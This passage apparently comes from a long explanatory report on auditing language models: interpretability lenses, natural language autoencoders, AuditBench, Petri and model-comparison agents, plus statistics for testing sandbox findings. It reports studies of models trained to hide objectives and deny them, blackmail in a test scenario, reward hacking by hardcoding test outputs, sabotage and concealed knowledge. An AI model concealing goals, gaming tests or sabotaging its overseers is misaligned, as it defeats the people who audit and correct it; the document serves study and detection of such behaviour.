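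The original runs are some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. In about 52 of them, the model stated no suspicion, and none of those ended in blackmail. If silence alone led to blackmail at the altered runs' 7 percent rate, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be only about 2 percent. But the model might have been silent in those runs because the decision was easy. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real but that the experiment doesn't isolate it. In most altered runs, the model still refused to blackmail anyone, often on ethical grounds.

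### An auditing agent with the lens

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an auditing agent running on Opus 4.6. In six cases, the agent investigated specific claims about what had happened inside a model, such as that it had recognised a test or planned a rhyme ahead. For each transcript position it asked about, the agent received the top 25 words from one layer. Another version of the agent used features from a sparse autoencoder instead, and a third used a natural language autoencoder, which describes an internal state in sentences.

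The agent with the lens did about as well as the one with the natural language autoencoder in four of the six cases. It scored lower in the other two, with 4.5 against 10.0 on reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) and 6.0 against 9.9 on an unexpected switch of language. It modestly outperformed the agent with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and did worse on one.

The answer key for this test came from earlier results with the natural language autoencoder, which gave that tool an advantage. In the language case, a model had replied in Russian to an English prompt. According to the answer key, the model represented the user as Russian from the beginning, before the prompt mentioned vodka. The lens showed no specifically Russian words that early, so the agent answered that it did not. The score can't show whether the lens missed something or the answer key was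 wrong.

In the reward-hacking case, the lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". The agent called its evidence for one claim "suggestive but far from conclusive". That seems sensible given three ambiguous words, but the agent lost marks for it.

Because the agent started from stated claims, this mostly tested whether the lens can help check an idea. It didn't measure how often an agent with the lens would come up with the right idea unprompted, or how many wrong ones it would pursue first. *How to train your model organism* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its auditing agent has to discover a planted bias and can use some of its limited turns on tools such as the lens. A language model judges what percentage of the lens's words are relevant to the bias.

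### The review Anthropic invited

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the research, and their commentaries appear together in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). One of the experts, Nanda, is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He calls the lens "clearly useful as a hypothesis generation tool, but less useful for validating hypotheses".

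Nanda's reasons follow from how the lens works. It covers only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it will miss some. It averages over unrelated text, so its directions contain errors. These errors matter more when a researcher changes the model than when they only read the words the lens produces, because removing a badly estimated direction leaves part of the concept in place and disturbs other things. Nanda expects many false positives and would not be surprised if the lens failed to help with a given investigation, although he says the same of almost every existing interpretability technique.

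The lens produces so much output that false positives are hard to avoid. A 100-token prompt read at 25 layers, with ten words at each position and layer, gives 25,000 entries. If one entry in 5,000 looked meaningful by accident, a reader could expect to find five. Gurnee and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some readings and haven't measured how common these are. The comparison model in the reward-model case addresses this problem, because words that look meaningful by accident should appear in both models.

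Nanda's team also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Middle steps in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Changing what the model reports having in mind | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
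| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result for two-step facts matters to anyone trying the spider example themselves. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and used closely related pairs, such as France and Paris, so a swap could work because the two are similar. He thinks the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may have come from a weaker model or from mistakes by his team. They built their lens from only 25 prompts, but tests by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even ten are nearly as good as 1,000.

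### "What does it mean?"

While using their lens on Qwen, Nanda and his trainees Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia noticed something that Gurnee and colleagues had not reported. After a line of verse such as "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence", and shortly afterwards it showed "song" or "poem". Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, so the lens can show ideas that would take several tokens in English.

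Nanda and his colleagues guessed that the phrases appear when the model is identifying the genre of its input. When they added a sentence that made the genre clear, the phrases became much less common and the genre appeared earlier. They then searched other texts for four such phrases and found them in crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. The phrases were also fairly common in ordinary chat data, which may or may not be because chats contain many ambiguous sentences.

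Nanda and his colleagues tested whether the phrases affect behaviour by weakening the corresponding directions while Qwen responded to puns, poems and requests for wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally pointed out the pun. In one response with the directions weakened, it listed the nutritional benefits of eggs. The researchers chose these two responses by hand as illustrations. For a systematic test, they generated 50 responses to each of six prompts and had a language model judge whether Qwen had recognised the context. Recognition fell more when they weakened the directions than in their comparison.

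They describe this as preliminary, for good reasons. They chose the six prompts because the phrases were prominent there, not for how the prompts responded to steering. Steering at a single position had no effect, and removing the directions entirely had little. They also say that steering may simply have damaged the model, and that the phrases may be a sign of confusion rather than part of how the model resolves it.

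The steering could well have damaged the model, because for each prompt the researchers used the strongest steering that left it coherent. A model close to incoherence might well lose the ability to recognise puns before it loses the ability to write about eggs. A fair control would be to steer the model equally close to incoherence with unrelated Chinese phrases, especially if the researchers also tested another delicate skill that involves no ambiguity, such as keeping to a strict word limit. Six prompts are also few, and, as with Lynch's December test, generating more responses to each would not show whether the effect extends to other prompts.

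The phrases may have a more ordinary explanation. The lens shows what a state tends to make a model write later, and Chinese web pages often follow a quoted line with a question about its meaning. If Qwen learned this pattern, the phrases could be predictions of the text after a quotation, unrelated to the model's own uncertainty. In that case, they should appear as often after quotations with an obvious meaning as after puzzling ones. The reduction when an added sentence made the genre clear is some evidence against this explanation, but that sentence may also have made the line look less like a quotation.

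Like the discovery of the glitch tokens, this one began with the model's internals and led to new prompts. But these prompts revealed no new behaviour, which fits Holtzman and Tan's view. It was already clear that Qwen recognises puns, and the phrases only suggest how it might do so.

### Can the lens detect hidden behaviour?

Someone who commented on Nanda's review had run a preregistered test of the lens as a detector. They applied Neuronpedia's Qwen2.5-7B lens to a model that sometimes followed a hint in the question without admitting it. On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746 and a method based only on word frequencies scored 0.690. This lead was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so they concluded that the lens was not yet proven better than a word counter.

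The comment does not name the metric, but the scores look like AUC (area under the ROC curve). AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

On that reading, the control result is a problem. The commenter removed the hints from the questions but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so there was no hidden behaviour to detect. The lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter describes this as chance performance and takes it as evidence against Nanda's expectation of false positives, but the whole interval is above 0.5.

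A detector can score above 0.5 here because the questions themselves may contain clues. For example, if the model follows hints mainly on difficult questions, a detector can do better than chance by recognising them. The lens's gain on the real task is 0.155 when measured from 0.591 and 0.246 when measured from 0.5. The commenter may have meant something else by chance, such as the score of a detector trained on shuffled labels, but doesn't give a definition. The comment is informal evidence about one model and one hidden behaviour.

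A second informal test found a similar problem. *A topic detector not a lie detector* used the lens to look for signs that a model was concealing what it knew about subjects covered by certain guidelines, including Taiwan. Prompts about China that were unrelated to the guidelines produced a signal 89 percent as strong. The test also preregistered a prediction that the signal would fall in a model fine-tuned to believe the approved answers, since that model would no longer be lying. Instead, the signal rose to 130 percent of its original level on relevant prompts.

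More formal studies have begun to limit researchers' freedom to choose the words and layers that best fit their data. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses the lens to look for written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, and fixes its list of words before the evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests whether groups of words can reveal that a model has recognised a test without saying so, and takes its range of layers from Gurnee and colleagues.

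Researchers have also started using the lens as a check on behaviour. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether a model that acts as if a false statement were true also treats it as true internally. It counts how often words related to falsehood appear in the lens while the model writes. These words appeared well above the baseline when the original model dealt with a false fact, so the measure can detect disbelief in at least some cases. The lens showed no sign of disbelief when the prompt had led a specially trained model to go along with the false fact. This absence is weaker evidence than finding the words would have been, because the model might represent doubt in a way that no single token expresses.

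## Audits with planted behaviours: how much free search finds

People rarely publish searches that found nothing, so known cases such as the glitch tokens, the goblins and emergent misalignment can't show how often free search succeeds. Audits with planted behaviours can measure this. One group trains a model to have a secret habit, and a person or an AI agent then investigates the model without knowing what the habit is. The first group knows the habit, so it can count failed searches as well as successful ones.

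### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known audit of this kind in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They audited the model that exploits supposed biases in reward models, which was later used to test the Jacobian lens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. It first read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The preferences ranged from harmless ones, such as liking recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

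Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but it makes sense that the team limited to chat failed. An auditor who asks for enough recipes may notice that the model keeps adding chocolate. To find the objective, the auditor also has to work out that this habit, the failure to suggest seeing a doctor and dozens of other habits have the same cause, which the model has learned not to mention.

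People can attempt such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start afresh. An agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13 percent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

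That is less than one might expect from many agents. If each run has a 13 percent chance of success, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43 percent of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75 percent of the time. Either the agents kept making the same mistakes or the program that combined their reports left out some correct ones. Anthropic developed its agents on this audit, so both figures may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

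### AuditBench

Testing with a single planted objective can't show which methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include always flattering the user, becoming drastically peppier as a conversation goes on, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. All the models in the main experiment are versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

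Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. When asked, the models trained on conversations confessed about 9 percent of the time, and those trained on documents about 51 percent. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method that only gave examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour and a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 1 and 2 percent respectively.

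The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a language model judged that any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with every set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

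| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, used by the agent alone | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

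"In bulk" means that a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them and passed the results to the agent. The three techniques gave the agent no advantage when it had to write the prompts itself.

The 35.5 percent is a generous measure of what free chat finds, because wrong guesses don't count against it. A hundred runs produce 1,000 guesses. If each successful run contains one right guess, about 36 of the 1,000 describe the planted behaviour. Some of the others may describe habits Llama already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not try to remove. But an auditor who didn't know the answer would have to test all 1,000.

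Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Success also depended on how the models were trained. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3 percent of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, and 22.2 percent on models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training. On the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

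Tools that look inside the model helped mainly with the easiest targets, where they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, these tools did slightly worse than chat. This supports Holtzman and Tan's view that prompting is the better way to discover behaviour, at least when a program supplies the variety. For example, when asked to write the user's messages, the model that praises Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then introduced itself that way and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

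### Evidence that the agent couldn't use

Several tools produced good evidence without improving the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, the agent never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

In other runs, the tool distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these. When the agent had read Petri's reports, it sent the model about a third as many prompts as it did without them. In half of those runs, it used its prompts to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised by itself.

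The agent also misread evidence it had seen. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's reports on the increasingly peppy model directly described its escalating enthusiasm, but the agent called it sycophancy. OpenAI's testers had similar trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025.

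### Natural language autoencoders

A tool that explained a model's internal state in plain sentences might leave the agent less to work out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one, the natural language autoencoder, from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* (here the whole list of numbers at one layer and one token) and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover the list. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction *h′* close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

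FVE = 1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − m|²),

where *m* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered *m* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the two first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would attend to while reading a given text. They reach about 0.3 or 0.4 this way, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after further training.

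Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the tool on the model with the hidden objective. In a typical successful run, the auditing agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the verbaliser's texts for that answer, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models. Agents with this tool could succeed without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, but it helped them identify the common cause, which is the hardest part to do through chat alone.

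The researchers had help that an auditor of an unknown model would not have. Earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model, and they applied the tool there. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its texts often mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The tool has also helped uncover a fault that nobody planted. The model that replied in Russian to an English prompt, one of the Jacobian lens's test cases, was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It sometimes switched to other languages too, and the verbaliser's texts suggested that it had become fixated on the user's supposed native language. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples whose prompts had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language. These examples are much stronger evidence than the texts, because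 the verbaliser played no part in producing them.

### Do the texts describe the activations?

A text can let the reconstructor recover an activation without describing that activation correctly. This is the main objection in Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that texts from a similar system by Slava Chalnev identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

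*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the objection on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and started another from false summaries. In one of these summaries, Claude described an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop as saying that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After full training, the normal autoencoder had an FVE of 0.70 and the misled one had 0.68, although 99.3 percent of the misled one's claims were implausible. The normal one's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during the training that improved its reconstructions.

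One likely reason is that even the false summaries quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, reached 0.67. So the reconstructor may need little else, and the verbaliser can write almost anything in the other paragraphs.

These were small autoencoders with little training data. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 does better. Of its claims about a text's theme, 64 percent were supported, compared with 28 percent of those about particular names and 24 percent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. But they could check only claims about the passage the model had read. A claim that the model "suspects a test" comes from the same verbaliser, and nobody can check it directly.

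Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead tested whether the verbaliser's texts were useful. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when reading the verbaliser's texts than when reading the passages themselves, so the texts brought out something the model couldn't otherwise report. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the method, so this is not an independent check.

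However, some of their scores declined after the first fifth of training, even as reconstruction kept improving. The score on their test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer did not improve after that point. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Someone in a prompt sandbox can test this directly by changing the prompt.

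### Agents that look for a named behaviour

Other automated explorers work more like a person in a chat window. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three language models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The auditor receives a short "seed" instruction, such as to see whether the target will flatter a user. It then invents a situation and plays every other part in it, including the user and any software the target tries to use. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then scores the transcript. Version 2.0 came with 181 seeds, according to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026).

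The seeds largely determine what Petri finds. Petri did poorly in AuditBench, which used version 1 with its default seeds. Many of those seeds give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage, and they do not closely match the planted behaviours. Petri's long conversations were still good at revealing deference to mistaken users, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports and 17 without them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an auditor's success in eliciting a behaviour can depend on the background material it receives.

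Sheshadri and colleagues mention two related tools. Bloom, also from Anthropic, takes a description of a behaviour and generates a set of tests for it. Transluce, the maker of Monitor, used reinforcement learning to train agents to search for prompts that elicit a specified harmful behaviour.

A search like Transluce's can show that a behaviour is possible, but how often the behaviour occurs in normal use depends on how often people write prompts that elicit it. Suppose an agent finds a type of prompt that elicits the behaviour 40 percent of the time, and one conversation in 10,000 contains a prompt of that type. The behaviour then occurs in at least four conversations in 100,000. The true figure could be much higher, because the agent may have missed other prompts that elicit it.

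All three tools need someone to name the behaviour first, so they could have tested ChatGPT for sycophancy but would not have tested it for mentions of goblins unless someone had suggested it.

### An agent that compares two models

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a less restricted agent in an informal 2026 research update. The agent gets access to two models, A and B, and has to find any interesting difference in how they behave. This gives it a definite task without telling it what to look for.

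Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, along the lines of "Write a haiku about a rainy Monday morning", and the agent can move on to other subjects. It has ten turns and can ask for up to five answers from each model at a time. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning. Its instructions are to start by assuming that the models are identical. If it notices a pattern, it has to state what the difference is and when it occurs, test this claim on different prompts, and look for prompts on which the claim fails. It reports the difference only if the claim holds up, and otherwise answers that it found none.

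Repeating the comparison on new prompts matters because five answers per model is a very small sample. Suppose both models use bullet points in half of their answers. About 7 percent of the time, chance alone will produce bullet points in at least four of one model's five answers and at most one of the other's. An agent that compares ten unrelated features this way has about an even chance of seeing at least one such contrast between identical models. If it then tests that feature on a new prompt, the contrast will recur in the same direction only 3.5 percent of the time.

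To check whether the agent really follows these instructions, the team ran it with the same model as both A and B, so that any difference it reported would be false. The team describes the false positive rate as generally low and thinks that further work could reduce it, for instance by having a separate agent do the validation. This control is valuable because it tests the whole procedure at once, including the agent's freedom to choose its own prompts, drop dull ideas and decide when it has seen enough. A formula for statistical significance can't easily account for such choices. Few of the human searches in the earlier cases had a comparable control.

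With pairs of different Gemini models, nearly all of the 50 runs ended with a reported difference. Few runs with identical models did, so most of the differences reported between different models are probably real. The team asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the three most interesting differences for each pair, and says that the differences held up in spot checks.

The control doesn't show whether the agent describes differences correctly, so the team also planted differences for it to find. They gave one model a hidden system prompt with a behaviour and a trigger, and awarded up to half a point for identifying each. In one case the model had to reply in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent reported that it did so for prompts of under about 175 characters, which is nearly the same, and received full marks. The agent was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger.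 In a separate experiment with subtler behaviours, the team had the model rewrite some of its own answers before the agent saw them. One rewrite changed the indentation of Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indented by four spaces and the other by two, but missed that the difference depended on the mention of an animal. A claim like this would pass the control with identical models and still be wrong about most prompts.

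The team also gave the indentation task to an agent that had access only to the altered model. The agent reported that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby and almost every vampire and chef Elias. This finding scored zero because nobody had planted the behaviour. If the report is true, this is the kind of habit that people discover by chance in a sandbox. Comparing the altered and unaltered models could not have revealed it, because both would have had the same habit. For the same reason, comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 might have missed much of their shared tendency to mention goblins.

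### Planted and natural behaviours

The agent had less success with a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman. It found that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting, and was less likely to say that it was an AI when safety was at stake. Spot checks supported these findings, but the agent missed the planted behaviour. Two other comparison methods also missed it when Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried them on such a model in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. A reader of DeepMind's update pointed out that the training examples were short single-paragraph answers, which would explain the change in length and formatting.

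A planted behaviour comes with side effects, which can be easier to notice than the behaviour itself. An audit that counts only the planted behaviour scores a correct report of a side effect as a failure. Success rates from such audits may therefore understate how many real behaviours a search finds.

In other respects, audits with planted behaviours probably overstate how much free search finds. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour seems to leave a compact trace. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the changes lie mostly along a single direction in the difference between the old and new weights. A habit that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. The auditor also usually knows there is something to find. On the other hand, AuditBench's models had learned to hide their behaviour, whereas ChatGPT didn't hide the goblins. These differences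 bias the result in opposite directions and nobody has measured their sizes, so AuditBench's 35.5 percent can't serve as an estimate for natural behaviours.

Including models with nothing planted at least shows whether an auditor raises false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an automated agent audited five models. They identified all three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. Also, an auditor who wrongly flags half of harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

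### People and agents

Agents can repeat an audit far more often than people can. AuditBench's comparison of 13 sets of tools took 11,648 runs, and no group of human auditors could have provided that many fresh attempts. Some automated methods need a lot of computation, however. Training a natural language autoencoder for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 occupied 16 high-end processors for a day and a half. The autoencoder's verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so covering a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

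Agents can also search more widely. Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read. People therefore spend less time writing prompts and more time deciding which results matter, a task AuditBench's agent did poorly.

It is harder to say whether people or agents are better at noticing what nobody asked about. Anthropic's agent revealed Claude's tendency to drift towards spiritual themes in long conversations, though nobody had told it to look for this, and the report of Barnaby and Elias may be another example. People often noticed something unexpected by asking a question that had little to do with the task. The clearest example is Betley's question about alignment in an experiment about code, which an agent told to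 investigate insecure code might never have asked. But no one has counted how many people have asked a model equally odd questions and learned nothing.

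## How to test a pattern found in a sandbox

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model to do small tasks, such as shortening an email or suggesting a name for a boat. Two of the answers begin with an apology, and the researcher notices that both requests lacked a final full stop. The researcher might guess that the model apologises more when the full stop is missing. Many sandbox hunches are like this. The guess could be right, since a missing full stop might suggest a hurried or annoyed user, but the only evidence for it is the two answers that prompted it.

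### What a search turns up by chance

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model writes a grovelling apology in 1 percent of its answers. A person who tries 50 prompts has a 40 percent chance of seeing one. If the rate is 0.1 percent, the chance is 5 percent. Most people who look for such a behaviour will therefore miss it, and their failure is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Even at a rate of 6 percent, about one set of 50 answers in 20 would contain no grovelling apology. People who do see a rare behaviour will tend to overestimate how often it occurs. One case in 50 suggests a rate of 2 percent, which is 20 times too high if the true rate is 0.1 percent.

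The researcher will probably try other changes too, such as adding "please", dropping the capital letter or writing in the past tense. Suppose they try 40 changes, none of which has any effect, and test each one at the usual 5 percent level, which means accepting a 5 percent risk of a false positive each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

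Tests that reuse the same set of ordinary answers are not independent, so the exact figure would differ, but the researcher should still expect two false positives on average. The researcher can correct for this by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests and requiring a p-value below 0.125 percent from each, but each test then needs roughly twice as many answers. Treating the 40 changes as a search, picking the most promising one and testing only that change on new prompts usually needs fewer answers.

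Choosing the most striking prompt also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose the model apologises in 10 percent of its answers regardless of punctuation, and a researcher sends 20 prompts ten times each. Each prompt has a 7 percent chance of getting three or more apologies, so there is a 77 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will. A researcher who reports only that prompt will claim a rate of 30 percent or more, but sending it another ten times will produce one apology on average. Betley and colleagues preregistered 48 further questions to guard against this kind of selection.

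### How far to trust a positive result

Even a well-designed test can mislead if most of the ideas that people test are wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hunches, of which 100 are true. If the tests have 80 percent power, they detect 80 of the true ones. At the 5 percent level, they also give a positive result for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 positive results are right, or 64 percent. In general, the share of positive results that are right is

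(power × share true) / (power × share true + error rate × share false).

Nobody knows what share of sandbox hunches are true. In AuditBench, roughly 4 percent of the agent's guesses described the planted behaviour. If only 4 percent of sandbox hunches are true, the share of positive results that are right falls from 64 to 40 percent. Low power also reduces the share of positive results that are right. It would be 55 percent if one hunch in ten were true and the test had 56 percent power, as a December retest with 80 answers per month does.

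A second test on new prompts helps a lot. If the first positive result has a 64 percent chance of being right, a second positive result from an equally good test raises that to 97 percent. But this assumes the tests don't share a flaw. For example, if a program meant to delete only the full stop also deletes the last word, the model may apologise in both tests for not understanding the request.

### Writing the claim down first

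During the search, the researcher should log every prompt along with the answer, the model version, the settings and the reason for trying it. The log should include the dull answers, because without them nobody can tell whether the two apologies came from five requests or five hundred.

The next step is to make the claim precise. "The model apologises more without a full stop" doesn't specify which model, which requests, what counts as an apology or how much more. A researcher who decides these things after seeing the answers can favour the claim without meaning to. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths, as *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explains. NLP is natural language processing, the field that works on software for human language. The paper recommends answering a list of questions before the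 study begins and adapts several such lists from psychology and other fields. The table applies similar questions to the claim about the full stop.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the researcher already have any of the data? | No, and answers from the original session will not count |
| What is the hypothesis? | A named model version apologises in more of its answers when a one-sentence request lacks its final full stop |
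| What differs between the conditions? | One character of the request |
| How will the researcher measure the outcome? | A judge marks each answer as containing an apology or not, using a written definition |
| Which answers will the researcher exclude? | Error messages and empty answers, together with the other answers to the same request |
| How much data will there be? | 200 requests, with one answer to each version |
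| What is the analysis? | A comparison of the versions of each request, at the 5 percent level |
| What would count against the claim? | No significant increase, or an equally large increase after some other trivial change |

Websites such as the Open Science Framework store these answers with a time stamp. Researchers can still change the plan if they report the change and the reason for it.

Fixing the amount of data in advance prevents optional stopping, in which a researcher keeps collecting answers until the result looks right. Someone who checks after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 requests and stops at the first significant difference has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive instead of 5 percent.

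### New requests and matched controls

The test needs held-out prompts, which played no part in forming the hunch, and the researcher should not write them by hand. The researcher may sense which requests will confirm the hunch. People also find it hard to write varied prompts. In the *ChainForge* user study (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024), 13 of the 21 participants only modified the prompt they had been given.

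A rule avoids both difficulties. The researcher could take a public collection of chatbot conversations, keep every opening message that is a single English sentence ending in a full stop, remove any that resemble requests in the log, and choose 200 at random. The rule also limits the result to short English requests, so it won't cover long documents or computer code.

The researcher then makes a second version of each request by deleting the full stop. Comparing messages that people naturally wrote with and without one would be easier, but people who leave out full stops may also write shorter or angrier messages, and the model might be responding to the length or tone instead.

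A third version keeps the full stop but starts with a lowercase letter. If it gets as many apologies, the model is probably responding to careless typing in general. This control matters because almost any edit will change some answers, as Salinas and Morstatter found when they added a single space to ChatGPT's prompts. The researcher should send all the versions in random order, each in a new conversation, so that a change on the provider's side is not mistaken for an effect of punctuation.

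### Scoring the answers blind

The judge, whether a person or another language model, should see only the answers, because the requests would reveal which version each answer belongs to. Before the test, the researcher should also define "apology" for the judge and decide how to count expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry to hear about your cat", as opposed to apologies such as "Sorry, I misread your email".

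Without a definition, people can judge the same answers very differently. Arawjo and his co-authors showed 21 participants the same rewritten emails from three models and asked them to pick the best model by two stated criteria. Eight chose PaLM 2, seven GPT-4 and six Claude 2. One participant praised PaLM 2 for its long emails, and another rejected it because they were too long.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance how many judges there will be, whether they need training and how to check their reliability. The simplest check, the share of answers on which two judges agree, can be deceptive when apologies are uncommon. Two judges who each marked 15 percent of the answers at random would agree 74.5 percent of the time, mostly on answers they had both left unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

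kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two judges agreed on 80 percent of the answers, kappa would be only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researcher would then need to improve the definition, ideally using practice answers from outside the test.

### How many requests to test

The number of requests depends on the size of the effect that the researcher wants to detect. For a test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, the number of answers needed in each group is roughly

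n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of apology.

| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | about 60 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. A test with 200 requests could detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent but could easily miss a rise from 10 to 12 percent. The formula assumes that the two groups contain different requests. Using the same requests in both groups usually makes the test slightly more sensitive, so 200 should be enough.

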